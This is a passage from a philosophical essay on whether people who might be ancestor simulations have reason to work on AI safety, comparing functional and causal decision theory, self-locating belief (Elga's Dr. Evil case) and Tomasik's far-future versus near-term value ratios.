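In a 2025 comment on *Our Reality*, Vladimir Nesov argued that all the instances of a mind within one world jointly shape it. He concluded that you should count each possible world once when deciding what to do, however many instances of you it contains.

Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely before you take your own existence into account. One contains only your original, and the other contains your original and 999 simulations of it. If you asked which instance you were, you might conclude that you were almost certainly simulated and that your effort was probably pointless. On Nesov's view, each world keeps a weight of one half. Your procedure determines what the original does in both, so your effort is worth 5,000 units whichever world is real, regardless of the number of simulations. This figure leaves out the burden your effort places on the simulated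 people.

Nesov also argues that you may be right to ignore some of your instances, even exact ones. Someone could write down an enormous number that encodes your mind, and you would have no reason to let it influence you. Nesov treats reality as whatever you should consider relevant, which for now is the physical world outside any simulation. If this is right, a simulated humanity should work on safety exactly as the original should. But Nesov accepts that the ignored instances should then not care what is happening to them either. That would be very hard for a simulated woman who is in pain or has children. Nesov allows that we might find other things to care about if we understood these questions better.

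Another commenter objected that being simulated might well affect what you should do tomorrow, for instance if you could guess what would make the simulators end the program. A third would follow roughly the same policy whether simulated, unsimulated or both, because a simulation is most useful to its makers if it works like the real world. That is sensible for someone who already wants to protect the outside world, but someone who cares more about her own world might do better to find out what the simulators want.

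### Supposing that a procedure gives a different output

All of these calculations require you to suppose that your procedure gives an output it does not give, which is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, thinks we have no good model of how to do this. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if your procedure had given a different output, the original would both have made the effort and not have made it. MacAskill tries imagining the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, that world would have no atoms or electrons, and so no value. Neither approach gives a difference of 5,000 units.

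Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason this way quite well. Mathematicians have long discussed what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. Someone using FDT also has to answer only a narrow question, such as how a prediction of her act would change if her procedure gave a different output. This is a reasonable defence of using FDT informally. Until you finish deliberating, you don't know what your procedure will output, so either output is possible as far as you can tell. But the defence leaves open how to do the calculation when the links are less obvious than those between two calculators.

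Schwarz raises a further difficulty about what else should change along with the output. A woman may use the same decision procedure for safety work as for keeping promises or looking after a sick parent. When she supposes that it outputs "don't" for safety work, she can either hold its other outputs fixed or let them change too. If she lets them change, the value she calculates for her safety effort will include every good thing that a conscientious original does. Schwarz notes that FDT would then sometimes favour an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation. Holding the other outputs fixed gives the expected figure of 5,000, but nothing in the theory so far explains why she should do so.

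One way to avoid the problem is to suppose something possible, such as that a person is the kind of agent who chooses A in the situation at hand. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't do this. The approach seems to suit ancestor simulations. If the simulators copied you from the original, and you were a different kind of agent, the original would presumably have been different too. But the same reasoning applies if they copied only your temperament. You would then have to suppose that the original's temperament was different as well, and the distinction between a shared procedure and a common cause would be lost.

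### Which systems run the same procedure

Even if we knew how to suppose that a procedure gave a different output, we would still have to know which other systems run the same procedure, so that we could change their outputs too. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't, and omits it when ours shows one. If the sign means the same in that country as it does here, the two calculators run different procedures, but if it means the reverse, they run the same one and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about whether they run the same procedure. On some interpretation, part of the American economy might run the same procedure as you, and you would have to suppose that it changed too whenever you imagined deciding differently.

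If there is no fact about whether the original runs your procedure, there is also none about whether your effort is worth 5,000 units or nothing. Some defenders of FDT reply that we don't need to settle what a procedure is. They say it is enough that somebody could find a rule for translating one system's behaviour into the other's, check it on new cases, and use it. The rule for MacAskill's calculators is to reverse the sign, but nobody has a rule that works for your brain and the economy.

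An ancestor simulation is a favourable case for this reply. The simulators would have designed their program so that a simulated woman signing an employment contract represented a real woman signing one, and they could test it against their records. The people inside cannot inspect those tests, so they would still have to estimate the probability that such a rule exists. A commenter under *Our Reality* argues that the program would not have to copy anyone's atoms. If you know the sum, you can predict what a calculator will display without knowing anything about its parts, and a simulation could similarly work directly with the considerations that shape a person's decisions. If so, a fairly rough simulation might share your decision procedure. The reply helps little if aliens made us up, because then there is no particular original whose behaviour the rule could translate.

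MacAskill also objects that many good predictions do not involve running anyone's procedure. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people came from. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, even though the reason for taking one did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski suggested accepting this result. If we do, some simulations of humanity no longer support the argument. If the simulators knew only your original's age and occupation, and gave you opinions typical of such people, your choices might match your original's 80 percent of the time, but under FDT that agreement would give your effort no value.

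There is also no obvious place to draw the line. A thousand simulations of you could range from a replica of every neuron to a program based only on your age and occupation, each slightly rougher than the one before. If an original either shares your procedure or does not, the value of your effort must drop from 5,000 to zero between two almost identical programs somewhere in that series. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could change what is rational.

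If you are unsure where the drop comes, the expected value of your effort falls gradually instead. If you thought there was an even chance that the five-hundredth program still ran your procedure, your effort in that program would be worth 2,500 units. But this assumes that there is a right answer about where the drop comes, which MacAskill denies. The alternative is to let two systems share a procedure to some degree, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to do when they allow for a predictor's imperfect model. Nobody has found an agreed way to measure that degree without using how often the two systems' choices match, which is the statistical correlation that FDT was meant to leave out.

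### Not knowing which procedure you are

You would also have to know what your own decision procedure is. MacAskill is glad not to follow any of the standard theories, and nearly always relies on rough rules of thumb. Most people do the same, and presumably so did most of the original humanity. On Schwarz's reading of FDT, a person should imagine that FDT recommends a different act, which changes what FDT's followers do but not what anyone else does. If a simulated woman took up FDT after reading about simulations, her original might never have heard of it, so the original's choice would not change.

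Most of us would describe our decision procedure in more ordinary terms, and could do so in more or less detail. In full detail, a woman's procedure includes her mood this afternoon and her conversation at lunch, and only an exact copy of her runs it. In outline, it might be "take the safety job if the danger looks serious and the family can afford it", which a great many people run. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her original ran the detailed procedure and a 40 percent chance that it ran the outline. Her effort is then worth 50 units under the detailed description and 2,000 under the outline. If she must give up 100 units to make that effort, her decision depends on which description she uses.

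She can make some progress by asking what her choice depends on. If a different mood or lunch would not have changed it, the outline is the better description. If a single remark at lunch changed her choice, the remark belongs in the description, and her original is much less likely to have run the same procedure.

### Getting the benefits without FDT

Both critics think people can have most of what is attractive about FDT without adopting it. Schwarz would rather make agents who choose causally but care about others. In a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone, each would stay silent if she cared about the other's sentence as much as her own, because her silence shortens the other's sentence. A simulated woman's safety work has no such effect on the original's world, so caring about that world would not give her a causal reason to do the work.

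MacAskill proposes judging acts and characters separately, both by their effects. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is better to be a cooperative person, because other people can often tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. But the original humanity could not see into a simulation its descendants had not yet built, and the only outsiders who could respond to a simulated person's character are those running the simulation.

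## Causal decision theory and the reasons that need no correlation

A causal decision theorist can accept that the original exists, reasons exactly as you do and has a future that matters enormously. She denies that any of this gives you a reason to act, because nothing you do affects the original's world.

In David Lewis's version of causal decision theory (CDT), you consider each hypothesis about how outcomes depend on your acts, and give it a probability that stays the same whichever act you are evaluating. In the test case, where you are certainly simulated, only two hypotheses matter. Either the original makes the effort, with probability q, or it does not. If the effort costs you 100 units, then

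EU(effort) = q × 5,000 − 100

EU(no effort) = q × 5,000

Making the effort has an expected value 100 units lower than not making it, whatever q is. As you come to expect that you will make the effort, you may become more confident that the original did too, but this raises the expected value of both options equally.

A friend who had read the history of the original world would know what your original did. Whatever that was, the friend would advise you to keep your 100 units, and you know this without asking. Simulated people who make the effort may still usually have originals with better futures. But those futures would have been just as good without the simulated people's effort, so each of them gave up 100 units for nothing.

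### Exact copies

This objection is hardest to maintain when the copy is exact. If you and the original are deterministic and receive the same inputs, the original cannot make the effort while you refuse. Yet the calculation counts q × 5,000 units toward the value of refusing, which treats that outcome as possible.

The difficulty troubles some causal theorists too. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks whether you must say that some deterministic theory is true, when asked, if you are confident that it is and care only about speaking the truth. Elga also asks whether you must take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's. A causal theorist would like to answer yes to both questions, but it is hard to find one way of imagining alternative acts that gives both answers.

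*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) describes Simone, who is convinced that the laws of nature are deterministic. Somebody offers her a bet on a statement about the past that she is 99 percent sure is true. She wins a $10,000 car if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the statement is true, the laws guarantee that she does not take the bet. Lewis's formula values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or about $9,900, although anyone in her position who accepts it will lose $10.

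Some causal theorists say that Simone should bet. Others, including the philosophers Sobel and Joyce, say that she faces no genuine decision, so there is no fact about what she ought to do. On that view, there would also be no fact about whether an exact copy ought to accept a job offer in AI safety. Sandgren and Williamson prefer a theory they call selective CDT. Under it, you ignore any outcome that could come about only by breaking the laws of nature, adjust your probabilities, and then reason causally as before. Simone therefore ignores the car and declines the bet. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, no outcome would break a law of nature, so you still take both boxes.

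Selective CDT seems to imply, surprisingly, that you should make the effort if you are an exact copy and are certain that the laws rule out any mismatch between you and the original. You then ignore the outcomes in which only one of you makes the effort, so making it is worth 4,900 units and refusing is worth nothing.

However, this result may require complete certainty. On a strict reading of the theory, a 1 percent doubt about the match means the ignored outcomes count again, and the effort loses 100 units instead of gaining 4,900. On a looser reading, you may ignore an outcome once you are confident enough that it would break a law, but defenders of this reading have to explain why 99 percent is enough and 98.99 percent is not. Sandgren and Williamson leave the choice between these readings open. A simulated woman could hardly be certain that her simulators had made no mistakes, so the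 strict reading would not help her.

### The chance of being the original

In the test case, you are simulated, but in real life you would not know whether you were. If you are the original, which has probability p, your effort can affect the large future directly, so a causal theorist can value it at p × 5,000 units. You give up 100 units to make the effort, so it is worth making whenever p is above 2 percent. Someone who follows Bostrom's early estimate and gives a one-third chance to being simulated has a p of two thirds, far above that threshold.

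Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a remark by Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that makes the same point. A man who believes he is Napoleon may know that nearly everyone with that belief is a psychiatric patient. Vassar advises him to act as Napoleon would anyway, "because if you are, your actions matter a lot". Suppose 10,000 people believe they are Napoleon and one of them is right. Each should act like Napoleon if what the real one would achieve is worth more than 10,000 times what each loses by acting that way. Each can reason this way even if he expects none of the others to make the same choice.

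This stakes argument doesn't necessarily get stronger without limit as the future gets larger, because a civilization with a larger future can also run more simulations, which lowers the chance, p, that you are the original. Suppose that one millionth of all future life consists of simulated people at our stage of history. If the future contains a billion times as much life as the Earth does in our time, there are 1,000 simulated Earths' worth of people for each real one, and p is 1/1,001. Multiplying p by the size of the future gives about a million Earths. If the future is a thousand times larger, p falls to about one in a million, and the product is still about a million Earths.

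This ceiling applies only if advanced civilizations do run such simulations. If you think there is a 20 percent chance that no such simulations exist, you have at least a 20 percent chance of being the original, so your effort keeps at least a fifth of its full value however large the future is. Tomasik allows that this defence of work on the far future might succeed for someone who thinks of herself as just one of her copies. He rejects it for someone whose choice settles what all her copies do, because her near-term good deeds could then have astronomical effects as well.

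A causal theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption cannot use the defence so easily, because that assumption favours hypotheses with more observers. If the alternative is a million simulations for each original, her 20 percent credence falls to about one in four million. This is awkward because the self-indication assumption is the one that fits well with CDT in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

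### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

All of this requires that a person can reasonably be unsure whether she is the original. Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that she should be. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message, and his experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. If the duplicate does not surrender, the Force will torture him.

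Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being the original and to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. The reason to surrender is causal, because surrendering will prevent his own torture if he is the duplicate. He does not have to treat his surrender as evidence about what the other does.

To show that the credences should be equal, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. Al and the duplicate both wake up however the coin lands. The coin has nothing to do with who Al is, so "heads, and I am Al" should be one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al".

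Now suppose the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up knew beforehand that somebody would wake in exactly this state, so waking gives him no evidence about the coin, and he should still give heads 10 percent. He should therefore consider "heads, and I am Al" one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Elga argues that the same ratio should hold when both men wake up. Being Al and being the duplicate are then equally likely after tails, and similar reasoning gives the same result for heads.

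The principle is narrower than the one Bostrom uses, because it applies only to people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. If you knew that one original and 999 simulated people had exactly your experiences, your chance of being the original would be one in a thousand. But the principle does not determine how likely those simulations are to exist, and it does not cover simulated people whose lives merely resemble yours.

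Elga is uneasy that, by this reasoning, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his own state of mind and all facing torture if they surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, and should not surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands more brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. The stakes argument is open to similar manipulation. If someone convinced you that they were running a million exact simulations of you in which safety work achieves nothing, the value of your effort would fall from 5,000 units to about 0.005, even though the danger from AI had not changed.

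### Predictors that simulate

A simulated person can also affect the outside world if somebody there acts on what she does. Some causal theorists use this idea to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the words in a childhood memory have an odd number of letters. A reliable predictor would have to model all of that, and Aaronson considers such a model another copy of you. You therefore cannot tell whether you are the person facing the boxes or the copy in the predictor's model.

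Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the payoffs. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If you are the real person, taking one box loses you $1,000. With equal credence in each, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. It is better whenever your credence that you are the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

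The simulated person has to care about the real one's money, just as the correlation argument requires a simulated person to care about somebody outside the simulation. When a reader raised the possibility of living in a simulated world, Aaronson replied that your goal, by assumption, is still to maximize what the real you earns. If the simulated person and the real one each wanted money only for themselves, the simulated person would have nothing to gain and the real one would take both boxes.

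Suppose next that the predictor is right only 75 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine that it tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you or fill the box at random. Your credence that you are the simulation should then be a quarter or a third, depending on how you treat the number of copies. Taking one box is better by about $249,000 if it is a quarter and $333,000 if it is a third, so the choice is the same either way.

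Cooper and colleagues then extend the method to cases where nobody runs a simulation. In one example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and reasons similarly but not identically. Dorothea can treat Theodora as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she chose and usually copied the majority. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives a credence of 6/7 to being inside Theodora's reasoning. With these credences, CDT permits Dorothea's best policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 88 percent. But it also permits her to always defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 36 percent, which is the worst policy.

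The method requires the other party's behaviour to vary smoothly with yours, or at least without sudden jumps. Cooper and colleagues also let you give credence to being someone whose observations differ from yours, such as a twin in shoes of another colour. Applying the method to the test case would require a woman who knows she is simulated to give some credence to being the original, which is a strange belief. That credence seems to be more a way of putting the correlation into her probabilities than an opinion about where she is, and anyone who rejects the third premise can reject it too.

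Without that move, the timing matters. Newcomb's predictor runs the simulation and then fills the box, so the simulated choice can cause the money to be there. Descendants who simulate their ancestors run the simulation long after the original humanity has chosen. A simulated person might influence what those descendants do next, but not the original choice about AI that produced them.

### Influence on the simulators

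The simulating AI in *Our Reality* would use what it learned to decide, for instance, how much to spend on weapons. If we built a peaceful superintelligence, the simulating AI might expect more peaceful neighbours and arm itself less. A causal theorist could count that as a benefit of safety work.

Tomasik thinks such influence is weak. One of his reasons is that simulators who wanted to learn about the universe in general would do better to ask an advanced AI than to simulate a planet of primates, few of whom do research. This is a good reason to doubt that our scientific discoveries matter to them, but it does not apply to simulators who want to know about us.

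Tomasik's other reasons apply to them as well. Our simulation may be one of a great many, and he compares its influence to one response in a survey of 5,000 people. If 5,000 simulations had an equal share in a decision by the simulators worth 5,000 units, ours would contribute one unit, and a single person's effort would contribute only part of that.

We also don't know what we should want the simulators to conclude, and their values may be opposed to ours. If a hostile AI concluded that most species build peaceful superintelligences, it might disarm, or it might attack neighbours it now thought were weak. Turchin says in a comment under *Our Reality* that if we are simulated for some purpose, what matters is which conclusions the simulation's owners draw, but he is unsure what he should want if the simulation is alien.

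A commenter there suggests a simpler way to affect the simulators, which is to pause AI for a limited time. If they are waiting to see what AI we build and will end the simulation when superintelligence arrives, a ten-year pause could give everybody in it ten more years. This reason for restraint is causal and does not require anyone to care about the outside world. But it supports delay rather than research into making AI safe, and it fails if the simulators lose patience.

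### When the two arguments give different advice

The table compares the value your effort has because you might be the original with the value it has through correlation if you are simulated. It leaves out costs and any influence on the simulators, and it assumes that anyone who counts correlation gives it full weight.

| Your situation | Stakes argument | Correlation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly simulated, an exact copy of an original | 0 | 5,000 |
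| 10 percent chance of being the original, otherwise an exact copy | 500 | 4,500 |
| 1 percent chance of being the original, otherwise an exact copy | 50 | 4,950 |
| 10 percent chance of being the original, otherwise a person the simulators invented | 500 | 0 |
| 10 percent chance of being the original, otherwise an exact copy, but you care only about your own world | 500 | 0 |

If the effort costs you 100 units, both arguments support it when you have a 10 percent chance of being the original, are otherwise an exact copy and care about the original's future. At a 1 percent chance, the stakes argument no longer does. (If you also count what the effort costs each of your copies, the two ways of reasoning can rank your options alike, as long as you don't know which copy you are.)

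The stakes argument works better than the argument from correlated choices when the simulators invented the people they simulate, because it doesn't require those people to resemble anyone outside the simulation. It also suits a parent who works on safety only for her children's sake. If she is the original, her children are in the world she may save, and if she is simulated, she doesn't want to help the original's children.

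Causal theorists and people who count correlation disagree most when you learn that you are simulated. The stakes argument then gives you no reason to continue, however large the original's future is. If you are an exact copy and count correlation, you may still have a reason worth 5,000 units. A causal theorist about to devote her career to AI safety should therefore be very interested in any evidence that she is simulated. That evidence matters less to a colleague persuaded by correlation, though under evidential decision theory the colleague would still want to know who the simulators were.

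## How much value remains when every copy is counted

In the test case, you gave up only your own time and money. But if your choice determines what your copies do, it also determines what they give up. A programmer who spends her evenings on AI safety might otherwise have volunteered at a food bank. If a thousand copies of her make the same choice, a thousand food banks lose a volunteer, and in nearly all of those worlds the safety work achieves nothing.

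Suppose there is one original world and 999 simulations of it. You don't know which world you are in, and you and all your copies make the same choice. An effort is worth 500 units in the original world and nothing in the simulations, because they end too early. In every world, it reduces near-term good by one unit.

A causal reasoner has one chance in 1,000 of being the original, so she expects her effort to gain 0.5 units of value and lose one, and she should not make it. Someone who adds up the results for all the copies should not make it either, because the total gain is 500 units and the total loss is 1,000. The effort is worthwhile only to someone who leaves out the losses in the simulated worlds.

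| What you count | Effort worth 500 units | Effort worth 5,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effects in your own world | 0.5 gained, 1 lost | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Gains and costs in all 1,000 worlds | 500 gained, 1,000 lost | 5,000 gained, 1,000 lost |
| Gains and costs in the original world only | 500 gained, 1 lost | 5,000 gained, 1 lost |

An effort worth 5,000 units succeeds on all three counts. The first two rows always agree in this example, because adding up all the copies multiplies both the gain and the loss by 1,000. Correlation alone therefore need not change what you should do, though it makes the effort look a thousand times more valuable. (The two rows come apart if you learn that you are simulated. The causal reasoner then gains nothing and loses one unit, while the totals for all the worlds stay the same, as long as the original still chooses as you do.)

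The same correction applies to the test case, where you gave up 100 units for an effort worth 5,000. If the original and 999 simulated copies each lost 100 units, the total loss would be 100,000 units.

### Tomasik's comparison of the far future and the near term

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik analyzes this trade-off in general terms, comparing acts meant to improve the far future with acts meant to help in the near term. His examples concern animals. Converting a lawn to gravel spares insects from suffering soon, while persuading people that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals might spare far more animals later. In the example used here, safety effort is the far-future act and the food bank is the near-term one.

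Tomasik measures amounts of experience in "sent-years". One sent-year is a year of a typical human's experience, and a year of a simpler mind's experience counts for less. The comparison depends on five quantities:

- *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, meaning the next century or two.
- *N* is the amount of experience in all the computations that an average civilization will run in its future.
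- *F* is the fraction of *N* that consists of detailed simulations of planets on the verge of colonizing space.
- *T* is how many times more it matters to influence a sent-year in the far future than one today, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to control.
- *D* is a discount for the greater difficulty of helping anybody in the far future.

The first calculation uses causal decision theory and treats you as a random draw from everyone who believes they live on Earth before it colonizes space. For each original civilization there are *E* sent-years of original life at this stage and *N* × *F* sent-years of simulated life. Your chance of being an original is therefore

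P = E / (E + N × F)

If you are an original, a far-future act can influence *N* sent-years, each *T* times as important as one today, with the discount *D*. If you are simulated, it achieves nothing. The expected value of the far-future act, *L*, is then P × N × T × D. A near-term act helps the beings now on Earth whether or not you are simulated, so its value, *S*, is simply *E*. Dividing one by the other gives

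L / S = P × N × T × D / E = T × D / (E/N + F)

In Tomasik's example, there are three simulated Earths for each real one, and the average future contains 6.5 times as much experience as the near-term Earth. Your chance of being an original is one quarter, so the ratio is ¼ × 6.5 × T × D, or about 1.6 × T × D.

The second calculation draws on Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and counts all your copies at once. Let *C* be the number of civilizations, and *y* the fraction of all this life on real and simulated Earths that belongs to you and your copies. Your original copies then live y × C × E years between them, and your simulated copies live y × C × N × F years. All of them perform the far-future act, but it matters only where an original performs it:

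L = (y × C × E) × (N × T × D)

All of them could instead perform the near-term act, which would help in every world:

S = (y × C × E + y × C × N × F) × E

Dividing *L* by *S* cancels *y* and *C* and again gives the ratio T × D / (E/N + F). In the first calculation, simulations make it less likely that your far-future act will reach anybody. In the second, they increase the number of copies who could be doing near-term good, which has an equally large effect on the ratio.

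Tomasik's full version also includes how many civilizations began as humans on Earth and how much of a planet's experience is human. These details do not affect the ratio if simulators simulate each kind of civilization in proportion to how common it is. If they ran ten times as many simulations of us as that, the ratio would change as if *F* were ten times larger. Tomasik finds the same ratio when all simulated people reason differently from all unsimulated people and you cannot tell which kind you are.

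The size of the future appears only in the term E/N. Tomasik suggests that E/N is below 10^-30, because the far future could contain so much more experience than the next century or two. If F is much larger than E/N, the ratio is very nearly T × D / F, and the size of the future stops mattering, as it did in the stakes argument.

### Putting numbers in

Tomasik sets *D* at 10^-3, which combines two discounts. The first is about a factor of ten for not knowing which acts do good. On many questions about the far future, he would be about 53 percent confident that an act helps rather than harms, compared with perhaps 75 percent for a near-term act. The second is a factor of 100, because later generations, or the AI systems they build, may undo whatever we achieve. He notes that people who want to prevent extinction may not need so large a discount, since a change in our descendants' values would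 not undo their survival. That may also apply to safety work meant to keep humanity alive.

He sets *T* at 10^4. The average would be that high even if only 0.01 percent of future experience were 10^8 times as intense as ours. He sets *F* at 10^-6, assuming that ancestor simulations of every kind make up one part in 10,000 of future experience and that 1 percent of them cover the period just before a civilization colonizes space. The one-in-10,000 figure would follow, for example, from a 0.05 percent chance that posthumans devote a fifth of their resources to such simulations.

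With these estimates, *T* × *D* / *F* is 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6, or 10^7, so aiming at the far future is ten million times better than aiming at the near term. Without any simulations, the same *T* and *D* would have made it 10^31 times better.

The result is very sensitive to *F*, the quantity we know least about. In the table, *T* and *D* have Tomasik's values and E/N is assumed to be 10^-30.

| F | Simulated Earths for each original | Advantage of far-future acts |
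|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 10^28 | 1,000 |
| 10^-6 | 10^24 | 10^7 |
| 10^-15 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
| 10^-30 | 1 | 5 × 10^30 |
| 0 | 0 | 10^31 |

Tomasik thinks the fraction of resources that goes into simulations like ours, *F*, could be close to 100 percent or below 10^-15. The advantage of long-term acts could therefore be as small as ten or larger than 10^16. Changing *F* alone cannot make near-term acts better, because *T* × *D* is 10 and *F* cannot exceed 1. But the estimates of *T* and *D* are not much more certain. If future experiences mattered no more than ours (*T* = 1) and the discount *D* were 10^-8, near-term acts would be 100 times better at Tomasik's own value of *F*. In an earlier, simpler calculation, he used a *T* of 100, a *D* of 10^-6 and a simulated fraction of 10^-4, and found the two kinds of act exactly equal.

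These ratios also include only each act's intended effects. In a companion essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that every charity has side effects on humanity's long-term path. A volunteer at a food bank, for example, slightly changes who flourishes in the next generation, for better or worse. He concludes that charities aimed at the far future are not millions of times more effective than others, and probably not even thousands of times.

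### Grilo's objection

Discussing Tomasik's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo argued that *F* should be far smaller than 10^-6. Grilo thought that if the future is 10^30 times as valuable as this century, nearly all of its computation would simulate the far future rather than planets about to colonize space. Grilo expected *F* to be roughly as small as E/N. Far-future acts would then keep an enormous advantage unless the discount *D* was also tiny.

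Grilo's view implies that only about one simulated Earth exists for each original, which gives you an even chance of being an original. This comes close to Bostrom's second alternative, that posthumans run hardly any ancestor simulations. Someone who accepts Grilo's view has little reason to worry that safety effort is pointless, so they have little need for the argument from correlated choices.

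But there is good reason to doubt that *F* is as low as 10^-30. Tomasik argues that a few people in an advanced civilization would probably value accurate ancestor simulations for their own sake, as at least one of the ten billion or so people alive now presumably does. If they controlled resources in proportion to their numbers, *F* would probably not fall below 10^-15 or 10^-20. Even 10^-20 allows ten billion simulated Earths for each original. However, *F* could still be far below 10^-6.

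Another participant in the discussion objected to estimating *F* at all. Most of the simulated creatures humans have made so far are characters in video games, and a creature in the game StarCraft could infer almost nothing about the people playing it. Our simulators might be just as unlike us, and might have simulators of their own. On this view, any value of *F*, and any advice based on it, depends on arbitrary assumptions. This is a strong objection to relying on the figure of ten million. But it doesn't help us choose between safety work and the food bank, because ignoring simulations has the same effect on the calculation as setting *F* to zero.

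The two methods no longer agree when *F* is uncertain. Suppose you are 99 percent confident in Grilo's value of one simulation for each original, and give a 1 percent chance to Tomasik's 10^-6. If you sum over all copies, that 1 percent chance brings the average to about 10^22 simulated copies for each original. Far-future acts are then about 10^9 times better, which is only 100 times the advantage Tomasik calculated. If you instead reason causally and treat yourself as a random draw within each possible world, you have roughly an even chance of being an original, and the advantage is about 5 × 10^30.

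The causal reasoner's result is a version of the stakes argument and again depends on rejecting the self-indication assumption. If she accepts it, her chance of being an original falls to about one in 10^22, and she gets the same 10^9 as someone who sums over all copies. In the essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik grants that even a small chance that our influence is as great as it seems could make the far future dominate again. But he calls that reply "itself a fanatical kind of wager" and suspects that it is at the limits of where expected value is a reasonable guide.

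### Simulations that last

All these figures assume that safety effort achieves nothing in a simulation. If some simulations run for a long time, their inhabitants have a far future to protect too. Tomasik imagines an original civilization that runs two simulations, each with a future one-fifth the size of its own. Far-future work inside those simulations would be quite valuable.

There is a limit to how much this can add. A civilization with the resources for *N* sent-years cannot simulate more than *N* sent-years of far future, even if it computes nothing else. Tomasik thinks it would more likely simulate about a hundredth of that. In the example with 999 simulations, long-lived simulations could at most double the effort's value from 500 to 1,000 units, enough to break even. At a hundredth, they would add only five units. (We could have more at stake if aliens were also simulating us in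 great numbers, but Tomasik sees no particular reason to expect that we are so popular.)

He also expects short simulations to be much more common than long ones, just as most companies and computer processes are short-lived. Even if simulators had unlimited computing power and ran universes from beginning to end, the civilizations inside might run short simulations of their own, and most of our copies could be in those.

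### Caring about more than one world

Premise 5 of the argument is that we care about the original humanity's future although it is not ours. An impartial person, who gives everyone's good the same weight wherever they live, accepts this. But she cares just as much about the simulated people who would have eaten at the food bank. She therefore weighs a gain of 500 units against a loss of 1,000 and declines to make the effort. A person who cares only about her own world also declines, because she expects it to gain 0.5 units and lose one.

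The effort can be worthwhile for people who care more about the original world than about the simulated ones. Let *v* be the weight you give to one unit of near-term good in a simulation, when a unit in the original world has a weight of 1. The near-term good given up across all the worlds then totals 1 + 999 × *v* units, so an effort worth 500 units is worthwhile if *v* is below about one half. If *v* is one tenth, for example, the total given up is about 101 units.

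A simulated woman might well have the opposite preference. Suppose she gives full weight to people in simulations and a lower weight, *w*, to everyone in the original world. If an effort is worth 5,000 units in the original world, she values it at 5,000 × *w* and counts the total sacrifice as 999 + *w*. She should make the effort as long as *w* is above about a fifth. This condition is less demanding than the strong reading of the argument, but people who care very little about anyone outside their own world don't meet it.

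The loss also depends on which simulated people are conscious. Suppose 900 of the 999 simulations contain a conscious copy of you, but only crude imitations of the people at the food bank. Those imitations lose nothing when you stay away, so the total loss falls from 1,000 units to 100, and the 500-unit effort is worthwhile. But if the loss is your own free evenings, every conscious copy of you still bears it.

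Tomasik excludes such thinly populated simulations from his formula, but suggests there might be 5 or 20 times as many simulations without animals as with them. Simulations with only one real person could take even less computation, since simulating everyone on Earth takes about as much as seven billion of them. He gives these one-person simulations little weight because their simulators would probably choose many different people, and few would choose you.

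### Whether a duplicate life adds anything

One reason to give simulated lives less weight is that many of them may be repeats. If a thousand people in a thousand simulations go hungry in exactly the same way, some people doubt that this is a thousand times as bad as one person going hungry. If exact duplicates add nothing and the simulations exactly replicate the original world, the loss from your effort in the example falls from 1,000 units to one.

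Tomasik replies that far-future lives might be repeated too. If every life in the far future also had about 1,000 duplicates, the value of protecting it would fall by the same factor, so the comparison would not change. The view favours far-future work only if future minds are more varied than the people in our simulations. They could be, since some civilizations might deliberately make each new mind a little different.

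He also thinks the view itself is wrong, based on an argument from Bostrom. If repeating an experience added no value or disvalue, torturing somebody in an infinite universe would make nothing worse, because the same torture would already exist elsewhere. Anyone who keeps the view has to explain why an experience adds nothing if its duplicate is in a nearby simulation but still adds something if its duplicate is in a distant galaxy.

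It is also unclear what makes two lives duplicates. If you and a friend run the same program on two laptops, the programs behave alike but run on different matter in different places. Tomasik thinks whether they count as one program or two is a matter of opinion. He adds that most simulations would differ in small details. If a defender of the view replied that near-duplicates also add little, she would seem to accept that the horrible deaths of identical twins with similar lives are less bad than those of two very different people.

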